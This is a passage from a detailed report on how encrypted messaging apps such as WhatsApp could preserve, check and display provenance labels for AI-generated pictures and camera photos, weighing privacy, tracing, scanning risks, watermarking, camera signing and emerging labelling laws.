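The app could instead sign a new manifest for the smaller picture, as C2PA recommends. That would require a signing key on every phone. The simplest options are a single shared key, which would let anyone who extracted it sign any picture, and a permanent key for each user, whose signatures would link all the pictures that person sent.

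Permanent keys would also weaken deniability, the property that nobody, including the recipient, can prove cryptographically that a particular person sent a message. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of content moderation under encryption, lists deniability among the protections in Signal's protocol. Single-use keys, like the Pixel's, would avoid most of these problems.

Secure hardware could make it harder for a modified client to send false information. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a proposal for cameras, keeps the signing key in a protected part of the device and adds proof that certified firmware made the signature. A messaging app could use the same approach, but Scheffler and Mayer warn that many known attacks on trusted hardware extract its keys. Requiring this proof would also probably shut out people who have good reasons to use independent apps or modified phones.

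It may be better not to trust the sender's phone at all. The generator could put a fingerprint of the picture in the signed manifest, and the sender's client could pass on the parts of the manifest needed for the check. The recipient's client would then make the same comparison as in Fairoze and colleagues' scheme, without a watermark. The signature and fingerprint, which were too big for a watermark, would add only about 80 bytes to an encrypted message. Attackers could still make a different picture with a matching fingerprint.

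A dishonest client matters more for camera labels than for AI labels, because someone hiding the use of AI can leave the AI label out. An app could therefore accept weaker evidence for an AI label, but careless rules would let people falsely label genuine photos as AI-generated.

The client would also need to write the record into the copy that a user saves to the gallery, so that the record is still there when the user uploads that copy to another chat. In the earlier tree of 1,365 groups, one hop in ten is a re-upload. If half the re-uploads used a saved file with its record and the other half used screenshots, about 79% of the groups would get a labelled copy, compared with 61% if every re-upload destroyed the label. None of this would help if the social network had removed the manifest before the woman saved the picture.

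### Checking pictures on the recipient's phone

After decrypting the picture, the brother's client could look for a manifest, run any watermark decoders it had and show the result beside the picture. Google Messages already looks for manifests. Scheffler and Mayer use the term "full client privacy" for a system like this, which gives no new information to the service or anyone else. Excluding corporate and network monitoring, 88% of the designs they could classify met that standard.

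A watermark check could find AI pictures that had lost their manifests before reaching WhatsApp, and it wouldn't need the sender's help, but generator companies keep their decoders secret. Meta could add a check more easily than other companies because it owns WhatsApp and has watermarked images from its own generator. It could put the decoder for those watermarks in the app without negotiating with anyone, but attackers could then study it.

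Small design choices could compromise users' privacy. Looking up one photo's certificate can reveal something about a user's chats, but downloading the same list of trusted signers to every phone does not. Crash reports and usage statistics could also expose the results of provenance checks if developers carelessly included them.

Apps could attach the result of the check to forwarded messages, as they do with the forwarding score, which would help people whose phones are too old to run a decoder. Newer phones should repeat the check, since an earlier client may have sent a false result.

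Screenshots would still lose the result. The client could recognise them by keeping fingerprints of every labelled picture it had received, but this would create a record of pictures the user had deleted. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) cites a demonstration by Neal Krawetz that PhotoDNA, a widely used fingerprint, can be turned back into a 26×26 grey thumbnail, which is sometimes enough to identify a person. Writing the label into saved files is safer, even though it misses screenshots.

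The display should also avoid reassuring people when a check finds no manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a manifest as evidence but draws no conclusion from a missing one. A "no AI found" message would mislead people about most pictures. When there is a label, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends letting people inspect the claims behind it instead of showing only a badge. For the politician picture, tapping the label could show which company signed the manifest and whether the app had checked the signature itself.

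### Looking up a picture on request

If the phone finds nothing, the brother could press a button to search an online registry for the picture's lost manifest. The simplest method is to upload the picture, but the company running the server would see it and could record who searched for it. Only the brother would have agreed to this, not his sister. Uploading may be acceptable for a picture of a politician, but an app should never upload family photos automatically.

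Sending the full fingerprint isn't much better. A company that wanted to find everyone with a particular protest photo could fingerprint the photo and wait for matches. Scheffler and Mayer don't consider a system compatible with end-to-end encryption if it sends fingerprints of all messages to the server.

The phone could send only the beginning of the fingerprint. Suppose a registry holds ten million 256-bit fingerprints, and the phone sends the first 12 bits. There are 4,096 possible beginnings, so the server would return about 2,400 fingerprints, or 78 kilobytes, and the phone would look for the match itself. WhatsApp users sent 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. If fingerprints were evenly spread, about 1.1 million of those images would share each beginning.

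Sending only the first 12 bits of a picture's fingerprint hides the picture from a server operator who has no other information, but less well from one who already suspects a specific picture. If one lookup in 10,000 were for a banned protest photo, a lookup whose 12 bits matched that photo's would have a 29% chance of being for it. Sending fewer bits would give more privacy but require a larger download. Compression can also flip bits in the fingerprint. If each bit had a 2% chance of changing, about one lookup in five would get the wrong group of fingerprints.

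Cryptography can hide the query more completely. With private set intersection, the phone learns whether its fingerprint is on the server's list, without revealing the fingerprint or seeing the rest of the list. With private information retrieval, the phone fetches an entry without the server learning which one. A simple version uses two servers that don't cooperate:

1. The phone wants entry 3 of a four-entry registry. It picks a random set of entries, say 1 and 4.
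2. It asks the first server to combine entries 1 and 4, using an operation in which any entry combined with itself cancels out.
3. It asks the second server to combine entries 1, 3 and 4.
4. It combines the two answers. Entries 1 and 4 cancel, leaving entry 3.

Each server receives only a random set, but has to process about half the registry for every lookup. The phone also needs the entry's number beforehand, so the method suits a watermark that contains that number better than a fingerprint that only roughly matches an entry.

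In the systems that Scheffler and Mayer surveyed, exact matching typically took between a thousandth of a second and two seconds, and fingerprint matching took about as long. The systems used different lists and hardware, and some did all the work on the phone, so this range is only a rough guide to how long a manifest registry would take. A two-second wait is fine after a user presses a button but would be annoying for every picture in a busy group.

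Keeping the matching private doesn't make it more accurate. The best fingerprint that Scheffler and Mayer know of wrongly matches about three pictures in 100 million. At that rate, checking all 4.5 billion daily images would produce about 135 false matches a day. A fingerprint that was wrong once in 1,000 tries would produce 4.5 million.

Searching for watermarks privately is harder, because the server has to run a secret decoder on a picture it can't decrypt. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, makes this possible in principle. The machine-learning filters in the survey typically took between half a second and ten seconds, though many were built for spam and similar problems rather than watermarks.

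Giving the brother privacy would also make the decoder harder to protect. Abelson and colleagues say that the only real known defence against model extraction is to watch queries and cut off suspicious users. A server can't examine encrypted pictures for signs of an attack, so it could only limit how many each person submits.

### Putting a list of known fakes on the phone

For pictures that fact-checkers have already investigated, the app could send the list to the phone instead of sending a query to the server. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, propose the following steps:

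1. WhatsApp collects fingerprints of images that fact-checkers have found to be misinformation.
2. It sends the list to every phone and updates it regularly.
3. The sender's client checks each picture before encrypting it. If there is a match, the client adds a warning or refuses to send the picture.
4. The recipient's client checks it again after decryption and can show a warning with details of the fact-check.

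A list of fingerprints of fact-checked images would be small. *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* (2020) describes a collection of more than 100,000 fact-checked images from Brazil and about 20,000 from India. At 32 bytes each, fingerprints for 120,000 images would take up less than four megabytes.

To estimate the benefit, Reis and colleagues looked for known misinformation in public political groups around Brazil's 2018 election and India's 2019 election, and found 135 such images in Brazil and 205 in India. In the Brazilian groups, just over 40% of shares came after a fact-check, which is the figure Melo cites. In India, 82.2% of 2,944 shares did, but one image accounted for more than 1,000 of them. Without that image, the figure was 71.7%.

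These percentages are upper limits on what warnings could prevent, because some people would ignore the warnings. The method would also miss some altered copies, because Reis and colleagues used PDQ, the fingerprint that failed on cropped photos in Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests.

The list's main advantage is that it could cover pictures with no provenance marks, including genuine photos with false captions. But a fingerprint identifies only the photo or video, not the caption. If BOOM put the Thai dog video on such a list, someone who shared it with the correct location would get the same warning as someone who claimed it was from Delhi. The warning should therefore describe the earlier false claim and link to the fact-check, without calling the video fake.

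Tiplines could help fill the list. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* studied a tipline from India's 2019 election. The tipline received 67% of the images, but only 23% of the texts, that people shared more than 100 times in public WhatsApp groups. About 80% of the most-shared tenth of images reached the tipline before they appeared in those groups. The study estimates that phones could identify up to 40% of potential misinformation shares in public groups if fact-checkers chose their cases well and responded quickly.

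Fact-checkers' time would limit this more than storage space would. Reis, Murai and colleagues (2023), in *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify Fake News Stories Shared through Images on WhatsApp*, found that ranking images by how likely they were to be fake could let fact-checkers find 80% of the fakes with up to 40% less work.

A tipline also discloses more than a list on the phone does. Someone who forwards a picture to it reveals the picture and their own phone number to the fact-checker, and may expose other people's personal information without asking them. Attackers could also misuse a tipline. Abelson and colleagues explain how someone could alter a prohibited image until its fingerprint matched an innocent one's. An attacker could similarly create an obvious fake with the same fingerprint as a real protest photo and submit it. The fact-checker would correctly rate the fake as false, and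 phones would then put warnings on the real photo.

### Finding trends in donated messages

Fact-checkers could choose cases more easily if they knew what was spreading, but collecting private messages in a readable database creates an obvious risk. Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues (2025), in *Synopsis*, built a system that counts similar messages without showing them to journalists:

1. A donor's software converts each message into an embedding that represents its meaning. It splits the embedding into random-looking pieces and sends them to different servers.
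2. A journalist enters a query, such as a claim that a politician took a bribe.
3. The servers jointly count the messages with a similar meaning, without putting any message back together.
4. They add random noise to the count before the journalist sees it.

The noise provides differential privacy. For any set of possible results S, it guarantees that

P(result in S, with a message) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without it) + δ

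A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance that is zero for the most accurate counts. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, the noise in a count would average two messages in size. That barely affects a count of 300, but it makes it hard to tell whether a particular message is in the data.

Each accurate count uses up part of a privacy budget for that day's messages. When the budget runs out, the system deletes the accurate data and keeps a noisier copy that journalists can search without limit. Journalists can also ask only whether a count has passed a threshold, which uses none of the budget until the count passes it.

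In tests on 34,024 Hindi messages, queries took about 30 seconds, and the accurate mode exceeded 94% accuracy on benchmark tasks. The messages were text from public groups, so the tests don't show how well the system would find similar pictures or videos. The donor's contacts also haven't agreed to take part. The system protects each message separately, so someone who posts the same claim 100 times gets less protection than someone who posts it once.

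Synopsis could show fact-checkers that the bribery claim was spreading, but it wouldn't label the politician picture. Xiao and colleagues designed Synopsis for an organisation independent of WhatsApp, and warn that a messaging company would have different incentives if it took part.

### Tracing a picture back to a sender

Message franking reveals the least of the systems that identify people. The sender's client attaches a sealed code tied to the message's content, and the server stamps the code without being able to read the message. If the brother reports the picture, his client sends the company a readable copy and the information needed to check the code. The company can then confirm that his sister sent the picture, but doesn't learn where she got it. *Outside Looking In* (2022) argues that franking preserves the properties people expect from encrypted chats, but tracing doesn't. Ordinary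 franking requires the company to know who sent each message. *Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) presents a version for apps that hide the sender's identity from the company.

Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart (2019), in *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, extend reporting to forwarded messages. Suppose the woman sends picture m to her brother, who forwards it to a teammate. F is a function that makes a scrambled code from a key and a picture:

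1. The woman's client creates a tracing key k₁ and a dummy key k₀. The server stores the code F(k₁, m) with a copy of k₀ encrypted under k₁.
2. Her brother's client creates k₂. The server stores F(k₂, m) with a copy of k₁ encrypted under k₂.
3. The teammate reports the picture, sending m and k₂ to the company. The server computes F(k₂, m), finds the brother's entry and decrypts k₁.
4. It computes F(k₁, m), finds the woman's entry and decrypts k₀. Since F(k₀, m) matches no entry, the chain started with her.

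Until a user reports a message, the server sees only random-looking codes. Creating and checking them took a client less than 50 microseconds, and the server stored less than 100 bytes per message. A service carrying a billion messages a day would need about two terabytes of storage a month. At WhatsApp's 2017 volume of 55 billion messages a day, it would need about 110 terabytes a month, which a large company could afford.

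The more serious problem is that the trace ends with the woman, who saved the picture from a social network and may have believed it. If a dozen people uploaded it separately, the trace would lead to a dozen apparent sources. Anyone who re-uploads the picture also starts a new chain and appears as its source. *thinking about traceability* (2021), a blog post about India's demand for tracing, expresses strong doubt that tracing would catch criminals who cover their tracks.

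Later designs reveal fewer people or require more complaints:

| Design | What triggers it | What the company learns besides the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Message franking | One report | Who sent it to the person reporting it |
| Source tracking | One report | Who first sent it in that chain |
| Path traceback | One report | Everyone in the chain from the first sender to the person reporting it |
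| Tree traceback | One report | Everyone in the forwarding tree from that first sender |
| FACTS | Typically hundreds of complaints | Who first sent it in that chain |

In *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging*, Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh propose source tracking as an alternative to traceback. It exposes fewer people, but a single report still identifies the first sender. Liu, Roche and colleagues object in *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* that a government agent who received a leaked document could expose the leaker by reporting it. Their system, FACTS, identifies the first sender only after many people have complained.

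FACTS counts complaints without revealing which message they concern. With a threshold of 100 complaints, it works roughly like this:

1. The server keeps a table of 96 million bits and sets them all to zero at the start of each day.
2. Each new message has a random set of about 740 positions in the table, which only people who have the message can work out.
3. A person who complains changes one of those positions to a one. Each user can change only a small random part of the table, so one person can't fill a message's set.
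4. The complaining client counts the ones in the set. If there are enough, it sends the company the message and a tag that identifies the first sender.

After a million complaints in a day, about 1% of the table would be ones. Complaints about other messages would therefore have set about eight of a message's 740 positions to one, and the threshold has to allow for this. In tests, the number of complaints needed varied by no more than about 3.5%. Sending a two-megabyte message took an extra 98 milliseconds, mostly network delay.

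FACTS still reveals who complained and when, and a large group of dishonest users can expose an innocent sender. A dishonest server could forge a message's origin. *Anonymous Complaint Aggregation* (2024) improves the counting by using exact thresholds and avoiding false positives, but it uses two servers.

*How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Branco, Green and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing only messages with long forwarding chains, to protect users even from a malicious server. The paper proves that the signatures can't stay compact if tracing begins just one hop after anonymity ends, so an efficient system needs a wider gap. This could be a problem on WhatsApp, where forwarding trees for misinformation in Uttar Pradesh were about five rounds deep on average. A system that protected senders for five hops and began tracing at ten would probably miss most of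 them.

Franking could be worth adding for abuse reports. Tracing is a bad way to establish provenance, because it exposes people who passed on the picture of the politician but doesn't identify the tool that made it.

### Could a label reader become a scanner?

Client-side scanning software examines material on a user's device and can report it to the company or the authorities. Abelson and colleagues argue that governments would press companies to extend a scanner from child abuse images to other material, because "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." Their example is Green Dam, software that China required on new PCs from 2009. The authorities promoted it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them. Its bugs let any website a user visited take control of the computer.

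The usual reply, that an on-device check reports only to the user, is not enough to settle the dispute. Abelson and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that antivirus software protects the user while client-side scanning acts against the user. But they also say their analysis applies to any scanner, whoever it notifies, including those that only show the user a warning.

The tools also differ in how easily they could be repurposed. A manifest reader checks signed records in a standard format, so making it search for a protest photo would take new code. A fingerprint matcher could search for the photo as soon as somebody added it to the matcher's list, and users might never know. A watermark decoder is less flexible, since it finds only pictures with a particular mark. But if the mark identified the account that generated the picture, a small change to the decoder could let someone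 use it to find the person who made the picture.

Scheffler and Mayer consider checks that stay on the phone less risky than scanners that report what they find, but warn that a small change could make these checks send their results to the server. Such reporting might begin with statistics. Reis and colleagues suggest that Facebook could optionally collect them on how often matches occur and on users who repeatedly send misinformation. Collecting the total number of matches might help researchers, but collecting matches by user would be surveillance.

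Blocking pictures can be dangerous even without reporting. Reis and colleagues also suggest that the app could refuse to send a matching picture. A government that controlled the list could then block a protest photo without learning who had tried to share it. An information label lets the user decide whether to send the picture, so labels are much easier to distinguish from client-side scanning than blocks are.

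One argument for label readers is that a government able to force WhatsApp to misuse one could also force it to build a scanner from scratch, since WhatsApp's client already handles every picture in readable form and the company can update it. This argument is convincing for a manifest reader, which provides almost none of the parts a scanner needs. It is weaker for a fingerprint matcher, because the company could no longer argue that searching for a banned picture would require a new system.

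Fact-check lists should be optional. The tipline study suggests running them like antivirus software, with users choosing a provider and deciding what happens after a match. Scheffler and Mayer describe a proposal that requires several organisations to sign lists of child abuse material, and fact-checkers could do the same to make secret additions harder. Individual users, rather than group administrators, should probably decide whether to use a list. Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 Indian administrators for *Creating Group Rules with AI*. Those who ran family and friends' groups saw little value in AI help with rules and sometimes thought it would disrupt relationships.

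WhatsApp could also run the checker in a part of the app with no network access and publish the checker's code. Anyone who wanted the checker to report matches would then have to change that separation, and outside researchers could look for that change in each update.

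## What could AI developers and camera makers change?

WhatsApp's photo mode discards a photo's provenance manifest before encryption. AI companies can't change that, but they can add marks that stay in the picture after the app rewrites the file, and help phones read them. Camera makers have a harder job because a camera's signature covers the file's exact bytes. Once the photo is compressed, the signature no longer matches, so something else has to link the compressed copy to the signed original.

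### Marking a picture three times

The company behind the politician picture could combine three kinds of mark:

1. It attaches a signed manifest and keeps a copy in an online store.
2. It adds a watermark with an identifier that leads to the stored copy.
3. It computes a fingerprint and stores it with the same manifest.

The fingerprint helps recover a deleted manifest and also guards against forged watermarks. If someone copies the watermark onto a genuine photo of a flood, the identifier will lead to the politician picture's manifest. But the flood photo won't match the stored fingerprint, so the software can reject that manifest.

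Young and colleagues worked out how far to trust each possible result, without running software on real files. They listed three outcomes for the manifest (missing, mismatched or valid) and five each for the watermark and the fingerprint, including database failures. They then gave a verdict and a confidence level to each of the 60 combinations that attacks and errors could produce. They assumed that a company such as Microsoft makes and signs the picture in a secure data centre and keeps the databases itself.

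Only 20 combinations earned high confidence. In 16 of them, the file still has a valid manifest. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. These are the cases that matter most for chats:

| State of the file | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid manifest attached | Media validates | High |
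| Manifest deleted, other bytes unchanged, watermark and fingerprint both lead to it | Match | High |
| File rewritten, watermark and fingerprint both lead to a manifest | Media modified | Low |
| File rewritten, only the watermark leads to a manifest | Indeterminate | Low |
| File rewritten, only the fingerprint leads to a manifest | Media modified | Lowest |
| File rewritten, neither works | Indeterminate | None |

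WhatsApp's photo mode compresses the file, so no stored hash will match it and none of the 20 high-confidence results is possible. Young and colleagues recommend that AI developers prioritise the manifest and a watermark that can recover it. They also recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. A tool that did this strictly would show the brother no label, even if the watermark and the fingerprint both led to the image generator.

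Requiring an exact match is too strict for AI labels in chats. An exact match shows that nobody has changed a news photo since the photographer signed it, but the politician picture is still AI-generated after WhatsApp shrinks it. Young and colleagues allow tools to show weaker results if the tools clearly distinguish them from exact matches, so the app could say that the picture appears to be a copy of an AI-generated one.

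Reading only the watermark does less to counter the trivial-edit attack described earlier than reading the full manifest. If someone used AI to erase a coffee cup from a genuine photo of the politician, an app that read only the watermark might label the whole photo as AI. With the full manifest, the app could show a thumbnail of the original and outline where the cup had been, as Young and colleagues recommend. AI developers should therefore record where an edit happened and make sure apps can use the watermark to find that record.

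### When the marks disagree

In the Microsoft scheme, a manifest whose hash matches the file overrides everything else, including a fingerprint that leads to a different record. If an attacker replaces a picture's manifest with one from another picture, the hash won't match, but the watermark can still lead to the right manifest.

This rule has a gap because the checker stops once it finds a valid manifest. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who removes an AI picture's marks, takes a screen capture and signs it as a camera photo with a stolen key. Even a careful checker could accept the result until somebody reported the theft. If the attacker failed to remove the watermark, checking for it despite the valid manifest would expose the conflict. An app should check both the manifest and the watermark, especially before displaying "captured with a camera", and show no camera label if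 they disagree.

### Marks that people can see

A visible mark avoids most of these technical problems, because the brother could read it in any app, even after compression or a screenshot.

Visible watermarks are difficult to place. Anyone can crop a small logo out of a corner. A mark across the whole picture is harder to remove without damage, but it spoils the picture for everyone, including the many people who use AI to make greeting cards. Removal has also become easy. Young and colleagues cite reports that Google's Gemini was good at erasing watermarks in March 2025, and that tools for removing them from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2 became widespread online that October.

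Visible marks therefore do little to stop the person who makes a fake, but they are useful to everyone who passes it on in good faith. The woman who saved the picture had no reason to crop out a warning. Because a generator receives the user's prompt, developers could have it put a prominent mark on realistic scenes with public figures but not on birthday cards. They could also add a spoken notice to cloned voices, though anyone can trim that too.

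Forging a visible mark takes even less skill. A politician's supporters could paste an AI logo onto a genuine photo of the bribe. Young and colleagues suggest a standard mark that means the same thing everywhere, and software that compares it with the signed provenance. WhatsApp's photo mode removes the signed manifest, so the software would have to rely on the watermark. But a missing watermark wouldn't prove the logo false, since many generators don't add one.

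### A watermark shared by several companies

The largest generators are moving towards using both a manifest and a watermark. OpenAI started using manifests in 2024, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In May 2026, it added Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, followed by audio in July. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) are expected to put both marks on most pictures, video and audio.

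Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* puts its own total at more than 100 billion watermarked images and videos by May 2026. Other companies have agreed to use SynthID, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names five partners:

| Company | Known use of SynthID | In the shared detector, October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
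| Google | Images, video and audio | Yes |
| OpenAI | Images and audio | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Video from its Cosmos models | Yes |
| Kakao | AI-generated content, type not given | Yes |
| Apple | Not given | "Soon" |
| ElevenLabs | AI-generated content, type not given | Not listed |

Meta isn't among the partners, although it owns WhatsApp and has the most control over what WhatsApp users see.

Until recently, people had to guess which company's checker to use. Gemini's checker recognised only Google's marks, and OpenAI's recognised only OpenAI's (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). In October 2026, Google opened a website that checks for marks from all four participating companies. Users have to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

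The brother could upload the politician picture there, if he didn't mind Google receiving a copy. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site deletes the upload after giving the result but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. The site warns that heavy compression makes detection less accurate and that a clean result doesn't rule out AI. When it finds a mark, it reports that AI probably made or edited the file, so it doesn't solve the coffee-cup problem.

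WhatsApp couldn't use the site to check everyone's pictures, because the site has a daily limit and its terms ban bulk checking by software. Google says people make about a million checks a day across its services. That is about one for every 4,500 images WhatsApp users sent each day in 2017.

Google and OpenAI also let outside software request checks, but the software has to send them the picture. To label pictures automatically in encrypted chats, they would have to supply a decoder that runs on the phone, where attackers could study it. Young and colleagues recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes a detector public. A company could follow this advice by adding two watermarks to each picture it generates, one for messaging apps and one for investigators. Attackers who learned to remove the first might leave the second intact. But each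 extra watermark can make the others harder to detect, so developers would need to test the two together.

When several companies share a watermark, a phone can check for it with one decoder, and there are fewer chances of a false alarm. But someone who learned to forge a shared watermark such as SynthID might be able to forge the marks of every company that used it, unless the companies had separate keys.

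Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better for measuring how much AI content circulates than for judging single files. They compare this to testing wastewater for disease instead of testing each person. Researchers could do this by running a watermark detector over donated WhatsApp messages every month. The count would miss AI pictures without watermarks, but it could show whether the share of watermarked pictures was growing. It would also need far less human review than the study in Uttar Pradesh.

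### Models that people run themselves

OpenAI can mark every picture from ChatGPT because the picture comes from OpenAI's servers, but people who run a downloaded model can skip the marking step.

A manifest is also a problem, because the user's computer would need a signing key. Young and colleagues explain that the owner of an ordinary PC can replace or alter any program on it, and so could make the signing program sign false information. The Code of Practice makes an exception for local software that can't keep a signing key secure.

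The alternative is to put the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. The developer trains the model to produce pictures that already contain the watermark, so users have no separate step to skip. According to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*, the draft code suggested this for downloadable models. It would also help small companies that build apps on someone else's model, because their pictures would be watermarked without any effort from them.

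Marking the weights would label images from people who use a model unmodified, who are probably most users. Someone determined to avoid the mark can still retrain the model, replace the part that draws the pixels, run the picture through other software or choose an older model without a mark. The developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The mark is useful only while somebody maintains a decoder for it, and a small research group may not do so for long.

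For pictures without marks, the remaining option is software that looks for signs of AI. Microsoft's team guesses that its own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Even if a detector misjudged only 5% of AI pictures and 5% of other pictures, false alarms would outnumber correct detections by almost five to one in chats like those in Uttar Pradesh. Young and colleagues add that people trust a better detector more, so its mistakes do more harm. They recommend such tools for forensic experts and trusted partners.

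### Cameras that sign their photos

Signing at capture lets a photographer show that a picture came from a camera. It is spreading from professional cameras to phones. Google's Pixel 10 signs photos, and in May 2026 Google announced signing for video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. heise's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* reports that recent Samsung Galaxy phones are also supposed to mark every picture.

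A signature from an app alone shows only that the app received certain pixels. In nearly all phones and cameras, the link between the image sensor and the processor has no encryption or authentication. *Signing Right Away* describes how an attacker can use an adapter that anyone can buy to feed a computer's video into that link. The device would then sign a fake video as its own recording. The proposed defence has four steps:

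1. The sensor and the processor check each other's identity.
2. The sensor encrypts every frame and adds a code that reveals tampering.
3. Each frame also gets a sequence number, so an attacker can't replay an old one.
4. A protected part of the processor decrypts the frames, makes the final file and signs it.

Phones are better suited to this than PCs, because they can already isolate sensitive programs from the owner and other apps. But the signature still can't show that the scene was real, since the owner can point the camera at a screen.

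None of this hardware helps after WhatsApp compresses the photo, so some link to the original has to exist outside the file. Young and colleagues suggest a shared system where photographers could store their manifests. If someone later signed a copy of a real photo as AI-generated, the earlier record would also show when the camera had signed the original.

*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) proposes a similar system on a blockchain run by journalism and press-freedom organisations. Without seeing the picture, the manufacturer confirms that the record came from a real camera. More than 1,000 cameras share each set of keys, which makes it hard to trace a photo to the camera's owner.

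The published design identifies a photo by an exact hash of its pixels, which doesn't support Ryan's claim that the check survives "all forms of social media processing". The hash survives the loss of metadata, but JPEG compression changes the pixels and therefore the hash. The check would find no record of a photo that had been through WhatsApp's photo mode. A fingerprint would still match after compression, but it would also produce the false matches described earlier.

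### Manifests with less to hide

Apps would have less reason to delete manifests that contained no personal data. The Code of Practice encourages AI companies to leave such data out or, when it is necessary or the user asks for it, to store it apart from the information about AI. An app could then delete the personal data and keep the rest. C2PA's existing option to delete an assertion works similarly. The assertion's hash stays in the signed claim, so anyone can see that something is missing without learning what it was.

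Deleting the location also deletes the evidence that could expose a false caption. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proposes replacing the deleted data with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. In the Thai dog attack example, the camera could record exact coordinates, and the photographer's software could replace them with a proof that they were within 1,000 km of Bangkok. That would rule out Delhi, about 2,900 km away, without revealing the street.

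The proof uses the standard formula for distances on a globe. With φ for latitude, λ for longitude and Δ for the difference between the two places, the software computes

a = sin²(Δφ ÷ 2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ ÷ 2)

The video was filmed within a distance R of Bangkok if

a ≤ sin²(R ÷ 2r)

where r is the Earth's radius. For 1,000 km the limit is about 0.006, and Delhi would score about 0.051. Sines and cosines are expensive to prove, so Awan and Collomosse replace them with simple polynomials. At the scale of a country, the resulting distance was off by no more than about 1.1 km in 99% of their tests. On a powerful laptop, making a proof took 0.64 seconds and checking it took 0.22. The proof itself was 768 bytes, small enough to send inside an encrypted message.

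Proofs may take longer in real use, because the timed calculation is so small that it appears to cover only the distance. A full proof would also have to show that the hidden coordinates are the ones the camera signed. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the Pixel 10 Pro leaves its coordinates outside the hard binding. A proof about those coordinates would therefore establish very little.

Awan and Collomosse use the same method to hide fingerprints, which can otherwise reveal a rough version of the picture. The registry proves that a picture's fingerprint is close to a secret one on file. This protects the photographer better than it protects the person asking. If it works like their version for faces, the brother's phone would have to send the registry the fingerprint of the picture in his chat, which would reveal something about that picture. Proofs also take longer for longer fingerprints,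 about one second for 128 numbers and 87 seconds for 2,048.

### Proving an edit without showing the original

Zero-knowledge proofs could also let a compressed photo keep its link to a signed original. The statement to prove is

there is an original O with a valid camera signature, and edit f turns O into E

where E is the picture that people see. The viewer's software checks the proof using E, a description of the edit and the camera's public key. It never receives O, which might show a face that the photographer has cropped out.

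This would solve a problem from the previous section. If the edit were WhatsApp's own shrinking and compression, the woman's app could prove without a signing key that her small photo came from a signed one. A dishonest sender couldn't use a modified app to attach a camera label to an AI picture unless a camera had signed that picture.

The technology has improved but still takes a lot of computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes PhotoProof, ZK-IMG and VerITAS. VerITAS works with C2PA-signed photos. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) compares all three with a simpler signature that survives cropping.

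| System | Pictures and edits | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoProof | Small pictures, several edits | About 100 times slower than ZK-IMG |
| ZK-IMG | HD pictures, several edits | From 5.6 milliseconds to check and $0.48 to prove |
| VerITAS | Large pictures, several edits | Needs a lot of computing power and bandwidth |
| Croppable signature | Cropping only | Faster and smaller than ZK-IMG |

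The ZK-IMG figures are the best results in *ZK-IMG* (2022). A standard phone photo has 12 million pixels, compared with one or two million in an HD picture. Checking a proof is quick, so the sender does most of the computing. If renting a computer costs one or two dollars an hour, 48 cents pays for roughly 15 to 30 minutes, which is far too long to wait for a photo to send. At that price, proofs for WhatsApp's 4.5 billion daily images would cost more than $2 billion a day.

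The limited range of edits these proofs can cover is another obstacle. Awan and Collomosse describe ZK-IMG and VerITAS as handling a small set of edits, such as crops, rotations and brightness changes. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* reports that this kind of proof can also cover scaling and compression, but a messaging app would need to prove both for full-size images on an ordinary phone.

Making one proof would be practical for a news agency that expected millions of people to see a photo. The agency could crop the photo, prove the crop and publish the result. But if the woman saved that photo and sent it to her family in WhatsApp's photo mode, the app would compress it again. The agency's proof would no longer match the photo, and her phone would have to make a new one.

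## What do labelling laws require of private messaging services?

India, the EU, California and China now have labelling rules that could push apps, AI developers and camera makers to preserve and display more provenance information, which few have done voluntarily. The rules mainly apply to platforms where people publish and to companies that make AI tools. None clearly specifies what WhatsApp must do when the woman sends the politician picture to her family.

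| Question | India | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do the duties start? | 20 February 2026 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for machine-readable marks from older AI systems | AI providers: 2 August 2026. Platforms: 1 January 2027. New cameras: 2028 | 1 September 2025 |
| Who must mark AI media? | Online services that let people make or share it | Companies that supply AI systems | Companies whose AI generators have over a million monthly users | AI services |
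| Who must preserve marks? | The same online services | Nobody, expressly | Large online platforms | Nobody may remove them maliciously |
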